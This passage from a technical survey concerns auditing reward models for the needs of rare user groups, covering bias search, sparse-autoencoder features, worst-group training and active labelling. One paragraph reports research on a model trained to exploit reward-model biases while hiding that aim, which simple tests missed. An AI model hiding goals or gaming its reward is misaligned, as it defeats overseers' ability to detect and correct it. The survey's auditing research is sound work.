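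The choice of measure also affects whether a small group appears as a separate cluster. *CB-SLICE* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that misclassifies blond men, some of them young and others with rosy cheeks. A measure called completeness is highest when all these errors fall in one cluster, which can hide the difference between the two groups. *CB-SLICE* therefore prefers homogeneity, which is high when each cluster contains only one kind of error.

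In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the amount a person has to read. Their program asks a person whether selected errors belong to the same slice, and uses the answers to classify the rest. On several slices of a toxicity-classification task, the best strategies, which asked about the errors whose classification was least certain, achieved competitive accuracy with 2 to 10 percent of the available slice labels. People had already defined these slices, so the experiment shows how few labels an auditor needs to recover a known pattern, but not how often she would notice an unknown one. It also tested toxicity classifiers rather than reward models.

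An error can be found only if someone supplies the correct label. If people without allergies judge all the held-out recipes, a reward model that ignores sesame warnings will match their labels, so clustering its measured errors won't reveal the problem.

### Disagreement among reward models

An auditor can also train several reward models and look for responses that they score differently. Ideally, the models agree where the data determine the answer and disagree elsewhere. Whether they do depends on how training handles the weights that the data don't determine.

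If the ten knitting comparisons are removed from the knitting example and training has no penalty, the weight on stitch counts stays at its random starting value. Five models trained this way all have weights of the same sign only 6 percent of the time, so disagreement among them would usually reveal the gap. With a penalty, all five weights are zero, and the models agree despite the gap.

Refitting a model from different random starts is a weak test. Eldagla and colleagues' ten refits to the same people gave almost identical weights, while fits to two separate halves of the people gave quite different ones. Resampling people is therefore more informative than changing the starting point, and it also works better than resampling comparisons. If one knitter supplied all ten knitting comparisons, resampling people with replacement leaves her out about 37 percent of the time, and models fitted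 with and without her differ on stitch counts. Resampling individual comparisons omits all ten only about once in 22,000 tries.

Luo and colleagues also tested an ensemble of many scoring layers that shared one set of features. Each layer had a fixed random component to keep it different from the others. The researchers used five examples of each kind of preference to weight the layers. With the smaller model, the ensemble averaged 72.1 percent on RPR, compared with 71.4 percent for a single layer. Its accuracy on user-friendliness was 51.7 percent, compared with 50.6. Changing the examples made no measurable difference to these results, which suggests that the layers were nearly interchangeable. Luo and colleagues also suspect that the layers lacked diversity. They did not test whether disagreement between the layers predicted mistakes.

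When all the reward models in an ensemble make the same error, such as rewarding an overconfident answer, their disagreement is small and doesn't reveal the error. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured biases in five high-quality reward models and found persistent problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. Shared errors can come from training on the same comparisons or, as the title of *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) indicates, from starting with the same pretrained network. Using different pretrained networks and different groups of labellers would make the errors less alike, but no ensemble can reveal a preference that none of its labellers has.

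### Automated search for biases

Wang and colleagues used language models to propose and test descriptions of what a reward model wrongly rewards. They began with 20 topics, such as Python debugging and requests for help with unethical behaviour, and generated prompts for each. Several language models answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. Another language model then used the answers and scores to suggest attributes that were more common in high-scoring answers.

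To test an attribute, a language model rewrites responses so that one version has it and the other doesn't, with as few other changes as possible. The strength of the bias is the average difference in reward between the two versions. A separate language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judges which version is better, in place of people. An attribute counts as a bias if adding it raises the reward on average but the judge prefers the version with it less than half the time. The program keeps the most promising attributes, creates variations of them, and repeats the process.

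After validation with three different rewriting models, 17 candidates from seven of the 20 topics remained. Ten of these passed a stricter test on new prompts. One odd finding was that Skywork-V2-8B often scores a response higher when it has extra spaces between words. The search found this because one sampled response contained a typo. The program tried spelling mistakes, which lowered the reward, then repeated words, which lowered it further, and then extra spacing, which raised it.

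A more serious bias appeared on questions about events that never happened, where the search found that the reward model favored made-up quotations from officials. Wang and colleagues then tested invented details in general. These raised the reward by 2.52 on average, which corresponds to a 93 percent chance of being preferred under the Bradley–Terry model, but the judge preferred the version with invented details only 16 percent of the time.

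The researchers also checked what the search might miss. They changed the rewards for three attributes, such as opening with "Sure", and counted how often the program suggested the right one. It still found the right attribute when random noise was much larger than the change, but did much worse when nearly all or nearly none of the sampled responses had the attribute. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only ten trials per condition. A property that appears in one response in a thousand will usually be absent from the sample, so the program will usually miss it unless it happens to reach it by varying another idea, as it did with the extra spaces.

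The definition of a bias excludes some of the most relevant failures. A reward model that gives allergen warnings zero weight scores a response the same with or without them, so the warnings don't count as a bias. An auditor could search for attributes that a judge values but that don't affect the reward model's score. The judge would still have to value what the rare group values, and a judge with typical tastes may see a sesame warning as clutter.

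*RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for 50 response pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B and reduced them to six possible biases, including a preference for redundant elaboration and prestigious language. A random sample of 50 pairs has only a 5 percent chance of including any pair from a group that makes up 0.1 percent of the data. *BiasScope* (2026) looks for biases in language models that act as judges. It adds known biases to test cases, collects the judge's explanations of its wrong decisions, and has another model identify new biases from those explanations. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) uses the reward model's own scores to guide a search for its failures, so no one has to specify suspicious attributes beforehand.

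A bias that such a search finds may never affect a user. Wang and colleagues point out that a language model might be so unlikely to write the high-reward text that it never does so during training. They still recommend looking for such biases, because it is hard to predict which ones optimisation will reach.

### Reading the features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's long lists of numbers from a few active features at a time. People can often name these features. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to seven preference datasets. They computed text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of text, for the two responses in each pair. They then trained an autoencoder on the differences between the embeddings, with 32 features per dataset and about four active for each pair.

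A language model then described each feature after reading five pairs that strongly activated it. The researchers checked each description by having another model apply it to 300 more pairs. They then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning, holding length constant.

Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences, the ways paired responses differ, from expressed preferences, the differences that predict people's choices. The step that finds measurable preferences works as a spectral audit that gives these differences readable names, and developers can run it before paying for any labels.

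It showed clear differences between two datasets whose labellers received the same instructions. In PRISM, where 21 language models wrote the responses, paired responses mostly differ in style, tone and willingness to answer. In Community Alignment, where one model was told to write four responses expressing diverse values, the responses differ more in content, such as whether they discuss social justice or give concrete suggestions.

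In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 percentage points. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because three quarters of the labellers described themselves as politically left or centre. After reading the examples, the researchers concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to these prompts. A reward model trained on this data could harm the few users who do ask for eco-friendly options by penalising those responses too.

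The method captured about two thirds of a conventional reward model's improvement over guessing. It is much less suited to rare properties. Four of 32 features are active per pair, so the average feature is active in an eighth of all pairs, and the rarest example that Movva and colleagues list occurs in 4 percent. They found that adding more features led to repetition and hardly improved predictions. But an extra feature could be crucial to 0.1 percent of users and still hardly improve overall predictive accuracy. The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding, so the analysis provides little evidence about those tasks.

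Because Community Alignment records who made each choice, the researchers could also measure how much people differ. The most divisive feature was paragraphs instead of bulleted lists. Most people disliked paragraphs, but an estimated 18 percent preferred them. The standard deviation of people's weights on this feature was 0.42, and no other feature had one above 0.22. These estimates come from a fitted model that assumes weights follow a normal distribution, which fits a broad range of tastes better than a small group with an extreme one. If 1 percent of people had a weight 2 units away from everyone else's, the standard deviation would be 0.20, which mild differences across everyone could also produce.

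Auditors can also read features inside a reward model. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), a feature for guidance and support has a weight of 0.00036 in the layer that produces the score. The weight shows how the model uses the feature, but not whether any training comparison determined that weight. To find out, an auditor would have to check how often the feature differs between the two responses in a training pair.

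Evidence that feature-reading finds hidden problems is mixed. Anthropic describes on its Alignment Science Blog a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers trained to exploit the biases of reward models while hiding this aim. Simple tests of its behaviour did not reveal the aim. A sparse-autoencoder feature related to reinforcement learning was active when the model exploited the biases, but nobody tested whether this would have helped an auditor who didn't know what to look for. Wang and colleagues also tried to find undesirable features that raise a reward model's score, but this was less successful than their automated search.

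### Properties that the features lack

Suppose a reward model's network gives identical features to two recipes that differ only in a sesame warning. Their feature difference z is zero, so h(z) = zᵀΣ⁻¹z is also zero, the lowest possible score, and the spectral audit rates the pair as perfectly safe. None of Σ's eigenvectors represents the warning, because Σ describes only differences that appear in the network's features. Clustering errors by these features or training an ensemble on them fails for the same reason.

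Kobalczyk and van der Schaar distinguish two assumptions. Latent positivity requires every combination of the relevant properties to occur in the data, and latent sufficiency requires the features to capture everything about a text that affects its reward. A spectral audit can reveal some violations of latent positivity, but it relies on latent sufficiency. If the features miss a property that affects reward, repeating the audit with features from a different network helps only if that network represents the property.

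Users who complain can name a property that no feature represents. In a service with a million users, a group that makes up 0.1 percent has 1,000 members. If 1 percent of them complain, the developer receives ten complaints, and one clear complaint may be enough to suggest a test. The number of complaints is a poor estimate of how common a problem is, since many people leave without complaining. Users also don't report harm they don't notice, such as the bad advice that the gameable users rewarded.

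Expert testers can write comparisons that the training data lack. A dietitian could take a good recipe, remove only the sesame warning, and see whether the reward model's score falls. One such pair can expose a missing feature that 100,000 ordinary comparisons would not. Testers can also report a problem before anyone has a metric for it, as OpenAI's testers did when GPT-4o's manner seemed slightly off to them. The developer then has to act on an impression.

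Developers can recruit people from the affected group to make judgements that other labellers can't make reliably. A developer could find 385 suitable people through an allergy association without screening hundreds of thousands. Association members may be better informed than other people with allergies, so the developer should also recruit through clinics or general advertising. The recruits need to compare responses that differ in the relevant property.

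### A workable sequence of checks

The cheapest checks need only the reward model and a few carefully written pairs, so they should come before any large recruitment.

1. List the groups and tasks for which a bad response would do serious harm, using complaints, expert advice and records of use. For each, have an expert write a few dozen pairs that differ only in the property that matters.
2. Score these pairs and calculate z and h(z) for each. If the model ranks a pair wrongly and z is close to zero, the features probably lack the property. If h(z) is far above the average for training pairs, poor coverage is the likelier cause. If h(z) is ordinary, check whether the labels conflict with the group's needs or whether nobody in the group supplied any.
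3. Recruit members of the groups with the worst results and let them judge responses that the system would actually choose between. Thirty independent judgements give a margin of error of 18 points, enough to distinguish an accuracy of 50 percent from one of 90. Collect 385 where a decision depends on a more precise estimate.
4. Search for groups missing from the list. Apply h(z) to responses to recent requests, cluster the errors on held-out comparisons, train several models on different samples of users, and run an automated search separately for each topic. Have people read the cases with the most extreme results.
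5. Test every suspected gap on new cases, because a search through thousands of directions or clusters will produce some false alarms.
6. Keep the confirmed cases as a permanent test and report each group's result separately. Repeat the test whenever the language model changes, since a new model may write responses that differ along directions that never mattered before.

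## Trials of changed data and training objectives

Developers can also use a remedy to test what caused a gap. If adding comparisons along a weak direction closes the gap and adding equally many random ones doesn't, missing coverage was the cause. Tran and colleagues ran the same test in reverse by deleting data. If giving existing comparisons more weight closes the gap, the data already contained the needed information. This happened to a small extent in the PAFO experiments, where extra weight on the minority's comparisons raised its accuracy by about three points.

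In the knitting example, ten of the 10,000 comparisons concern stitch counts. With a penalty on large weights and a seven-to-three split in the labels, the fitted weight was 0.16. Counting each of the ten comparisons 100 times raises it to 0.81, close to the 0.85 that would be fitted without a penalty. But the weight still depends on only ten labels. If they had split three to seven by bad luck, the same reweighting would have moved the weight from −0.16 to −0.81. About 500 new knitting comparisons would correct such an error. Reweighting cannot help if the data contain no knitting comparisons.

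If training on several hundred targeted comparisons doesn't close the gap, the model's features may not capture the property, or the model may be using a single score for people who want opposite things.

### Training for the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues published in 2024, changes the training objective and leaves the data alone. It sorts labellers into groups and fits a separate reward model to each group's comparisons. It then trains the language model π to maximise

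min over groups u of { E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) }.

The KL term is the usual penalty, of strength β, for departing from the original model π_ref. Each update helps whichever group has the lowest average reward at that point.

A small group's reward model has little data to learn from. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated one of the original experiments with smaller and smaller minorities. A language model continued film reviews for simulated labellers, most of whom liked positive text while the rest liked short text. The minority had to make up about 20 percent of the labellers before its results came close to the majority's.

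Their alternative keeps the worst-group objective but lets the groups share what they have in common. The reward of group u is

r_u(x, y) = ⟨φ(x, y), B w_u⟩.

The matrix B has K columns, each a direction in feature space, and all groups' comparisons help determine them. The vector w_u measures how much each column matters to group u. Its entries are never negative and add up to 1.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared the two methods on film reviews and mathematics. In the film-review task, the majority now wanted only short text, while the minority's score was 70 percent positive sentiment and 30 percent brevity. In the mathematics task, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved GSM8K problems. Both groups gave correct answers a weight of 20 percent. The majority gave the other 80 percent to brevity, while the minority gave it to Socratic, step-by-step explanation. The table shows the minority's average true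 score, and its last row is for language models trained on the true scores.

| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, shared features | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
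| Trained on true scores | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

The shortfall from the last row is close to regret and is measured separately for the minority. With a minority of 1 percent, sharing features closed 44 percent of MaxMin's shortfall on reviews and 40 percent on mathematics. With 15 or 20 percent, MaxMin served the minority better on mathematics than the shared method did. The shared method's mathematics score fell from 0.310 to 0.270 as the minority supplied more data, which a shortage of data can't explain. MaxMin's scores also varied by much more than the published margins of 0.002 to 0.004, so those margins probably leave out variation between training runs.

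The majority's review score measures only brevity, so subtracting 30 percent of it from the minority's score leaves the contribution of sentiment, assuming that both scores measure brevity in the same way. With a minority of 1 percent, sharing raised brevity from 0.445 to 0.693 but sentiment only from about 0.65 to 0.68. The model trained on true scores reached 0.79 for sentiment. About three quarters of the minority's gain therefore came from brevity, which everybody wanted. With a minority of 20 percent, sentiment fell slightly, from 0.74 to 0.71. The trial gives little evidence that sharing recovers a preference that only the minority has.

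Mukherjee and colleagues overstate what the method can guarantee when they say that every group's error shrinks as the whole data set grows. Even if B were known exactly, w_u would have to be estimated from group u's own labels, and one label can't determine it. Their proof fails where it replaces the groups' different errors with a single common one.

It is also unclear why sharing helped in these experiments. They had two groups and at least two columns, so each group could have had its own column. An exact fit would then produce the same two reward models as separate training. The gains probably arise during training, when the majority's comparisons shape a layer that the minority's part of the network also uses.

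Sharing features can lower the majority's score. In a third task, on dialogue, the majority wanted mostly harmless replies and the minority wanted only helpful ones. With a 1 percent minority, the majority scored −0.329 with shared features and −0.119 with MaxMin. The minority scored 0.017 with shared features and −0.038 with MaxMin, a difference not much larger than the margin of error.

### Regret in place of reward

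MaxMin has another weakness, which more data wouldn't fix. Adding 3 to all of one group's scores doesn't change any predicted choices, but it can change which group counts as worst off. In the recipe example, recipe A is worth 2 to both kinds of cook, while recipe B is worth 1 to cooks without allergies and 4 to the allergic cook. MaxMin picks A, whose lowest reward is 2. If we add 3 to every score of the cooks without allergies, MaxMin picks B, whose lowest reward is now 4.

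*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) instead minimises the largest regret of any group. Regret is a difference between two rewards of the same group, so the added constant cancels. Recipe A gives the two groups regrets of 0 and 2, and recipe B gives them 1 and 0, so this criterion picks B in both cases. The criterion still depends on how consistently each group chooses, because that sets the scale of the group's rewards.

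The method needs no group labels. It estimates the probability that each labeller belongs to each of K hidden types, trains a language model for each type on comparisons weighted by these probabilities, and repeats both steps. It then trains a single model for all labellers on the same comparisons. Every few batches, it multiplies the weight of type k by exp(ηR_k), where R_k is that type's estimated regret and η is a step size.

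This method only reweights the existing data, so it cannot supply information that the data lack. It also computes R_k from the language models it trained for each type, and so relies on those models being right. For a rare type they may be badly wrong, and the method would then protect the group from a regret that does not exist.

Chidambaram and colleagues also show that asking labellers to choose among three responses can provide information about how tastes are distributed that choices between two can't. If each labeller makes a single choice between two responses, two opposed groups can look like one indifferent group, however many labellers there are. With three responses that have 1, 0 and −1 units of some property, people who don't care about the property choose each response a third of the time. If half the population gives the property a weight of 2 and half gives it −2, people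 choose the middle response only 12 percent of the time.

Chidambaram and colleagues prove that, for linear rewards, one choice among three responses per person is enough to identify the distribution of tastes. For a rare group, this works only in principle. If 1 percent of people are divided in this way and the rest have no preference, the middle response's share falls from 33.3 to 33.1 percent. That drop would equal two standard errors only with about 190,000 choices.

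### Choosing what to label

Developers who can pay for new labels have to decide where to spend the money. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, study this in simulated control tasks. They start with a fixed pool of recorded steps and pay to learn the true reward of some of them. For a step with features φ, the uncertainty of a linear reward model is

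σ(φ) = √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ), with Λ = λI + Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ,

where the sum runs over the labelled steps and λ is a small constant. Apart from λ and a change of scale, σ² is the leverage score from the spectral audit.

Suppose λ is 1 and there are 99 labels along direction 1 and none along direction 2. Then σ² for a unit step is 0.01 along direction 1 and 1 along direction 2. One more label along direction 1 lowers σ² there from 0.01 to 0.0099, while one label along direction 2 lowers σ² there from 1 to 0.5.

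A rare direction gets more than its share of labels even if the aim is to minimise average uncertainty. If 1 percent of cases vary along direction 2 and the rest along direction 1, the best plan assigns about 9 percent of the labels to direction 2. Compared with random labelling, this cuts the standard error of the weight on direction 2 to a third and raises that of the weight on direction 1 by about 4 percent.

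Because uncertainty matters only where it can affect a decision, Zhang and colleagues multiply the uncertainty term σ²/(1 + σ²) by an estimate of how likely a step is to lead to high rewards, and label the steps with the largest product. The table shows the share of states that needed labels before the learned behaviour reached 95 percent of the reward achievable with full labelling.

| Task | Uncertainty and relevance | Uncertainty only | Random |
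|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 0.20% | 1.96% | 2.25% |
| Large maze | 0.15% | 2.79% | 2.88% |
| Running robot | 0.71% | 2.49% | 7.06% |

Random labelling used the same pool, the same type of reward model and the same learner, so the number of labels doesn't explain the difference. In the large maze, reducing uncertainty without regard to relevance was hardly better than random labelling. In a small artificial world that satisfies the theory's assumptions exactly, the targeted method reached 95 percent with 12 labels, while random labelling took 132.

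These tasks have one reward and no groups of users. The estimate of relevance could work against a rare group because it comes from the current reward model. If that model gives allergen warnings no weight, recipes with warnings don't look promising, and the method is less likely to query them. Zhang and colleagues mix in the ordinary distribution of the pool, which limits this problem but doesn't remove it.

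They also state that if the pool lacks a direction that the best behaviour uses, no such method can recover it through its choice of labels.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, choose comparisons instead of single steps. Their method keeps a probability distribution over possible reward models, draws samples from it, and asks about the pair with the highest expected information gain:

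gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If one sampled model gives response A a 95 percent chance of winning and another gives it 5 percent, the average prediction is 50 percent and the gain is 0.71 bits. If both models give it 50 percent, the gain is zero. The method therefore does not collect labels for pairs of responses that people like equally.

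Zhou and Biyik tested five ways of representing uncertainty on 12 simulated control tasks, mostly with 60 comparisons each. For all five, reward models trained on comparisons chosen by information gain predicted held-out choices at least as well as those trained on random comparisons. Simpler rules, such as choosing the comparisons on which the sampled models disagree most, did worse than random choice for at least one of the five. Policies trained on the actively learned rewards all earned similar returns, so the methods' differences in predictive fit hardly affected behaviour.

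The method assumes a single annotator, and Zhou and Biyik warn that it may neglect minority preferences. With labels from many real people, none of the five versions predicted choices well. To save computing time, the method tracks uncertainty along only 200 directions in the space of the network's weights, usually chosen from a short warm-up on a small data set. The sampled models can't differ along any other direction, so a preference that had no effect on the warm-up may never prompt a question.

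In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) look for the reward errors that optimisation exploits. They train a policy on a reward function written by a person, then ask people to compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy. Where the reward function ranked a pair wrongly, training on these comparisons tends to lower the score of the behaviour people rejected and leave the score of the one they preferred unchanged. On benchmarks built to provoke such exploitation, this method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward function from scratch.

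A similar approach could work for rare requests. In the knitting example with a negative weight, the top-scoring pattern is the worst of the 16, so a knitter who compares it with an ordinary one will usually expose the error. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues didn't study groups of users, and the people asked to compare patterns would still have to include a knitter.

### Lowering uncertain scores

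Pessimism leaves the uncertainty in place and steers the language model away from it. The penalised score is

r̃(x, y) = φ(x, y)ᵀθ̂ − α · √(φ(x, y)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(x, y)),

where θ̂ contains the fitted weights and α sets the degree of caution. Zhang and colleagues use this score, with negative values replaced by zero because their rewards are never negative. They make α large enough that, with high probability, the penalised score never exceeds the true reward.

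In the knitting example, each feature is measured from its value in an ordinary response, and λ is 1. With two features, 10,000 labels, a noise level of 0.5 and 95 percent confidence, the formula of Zhang and colleagues gives an α of about 3.9. A response that is one unit clearer than usual then gets a penalty of 0.04. A pattern whose stitch counts are one unit better than usual gets a penalty of 1.18, because only ten comparisons cover stitch counts. If labelers preferred the better pattern in seven of those ten comparisons, the fitted weight is 0.85, and the better pattern scores 0.85 − 1.18 = −0.33, which ranks it below an ordinary pattern with a score of 0.

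In about 3 percent of ten-pair data sets the fitted weight is negative, and the penalty then nearly always prevents the worst outcome for knitters, a system that seeks out wrong stitch counts. But in another 43 percent, where six or seven labels favour the better pattern, the penalty stops the system from seeking out correct stitch counts. The knitter then gets a clear but mediocre pattern only because the developers had little data about what she needs. With about 500 knitting comparisons, the penalty would fall to 0.17, too small to matter much.

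SharedRep-RLHF also subtracts a penalty, but it calculates a single penalty for all groups from their combined comparisons. The penalty is therefore no larger for a group that supplied few labels. Neither Mukherjee and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report how much pessimism harms users with rare needs.

### What each remedy needs and costs

| Remedy | What it needs | Effect on the majority | What the trials measured |
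|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group training | Group labels or clusters, and enough data from each group | Loses reward when another group has less | True average score of each group |
| Shared features | Group labels, and tastes that overlap | Gained on film reviews, lost on dialogue | True average score of each group |
| Targeted labelling | Responses that vary along the weak direction, and people who can judge them | Gets slightly fewer labels | True return for one reward, or fit to held-out choices |
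| Pessimism | A measure of uncertainty | Small penalty where coverage is good | No separate result for rare users |

Only the trials by Mukherjee and colleagues come close to measuring a small group's regret. The PAFO experiments measured accuracy, and the control tasks measured returns on a single objective that everybody shares. None of these trials compared a small group's regret between a run that gave the group targeted comparisons and one that gave it the same number of random comparisons.

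Minimising the largest regret requires no group labels, but it requires either several choices from each person or questions with three options. The majority has to accept some regret whenever this reduces the regret of a worse-off group.

If the features lack a property, none of these training objectives can add it. Developers then need a stronger base model or enough new comparisons to retrain the features. The larger model that Luo and colleagues tested came from a different model family, so its better results can't be attributed to better features alone. A cleaner trial would fit the same comparisons on top of several pretrained networks and test each by deleting only the sesame warning.
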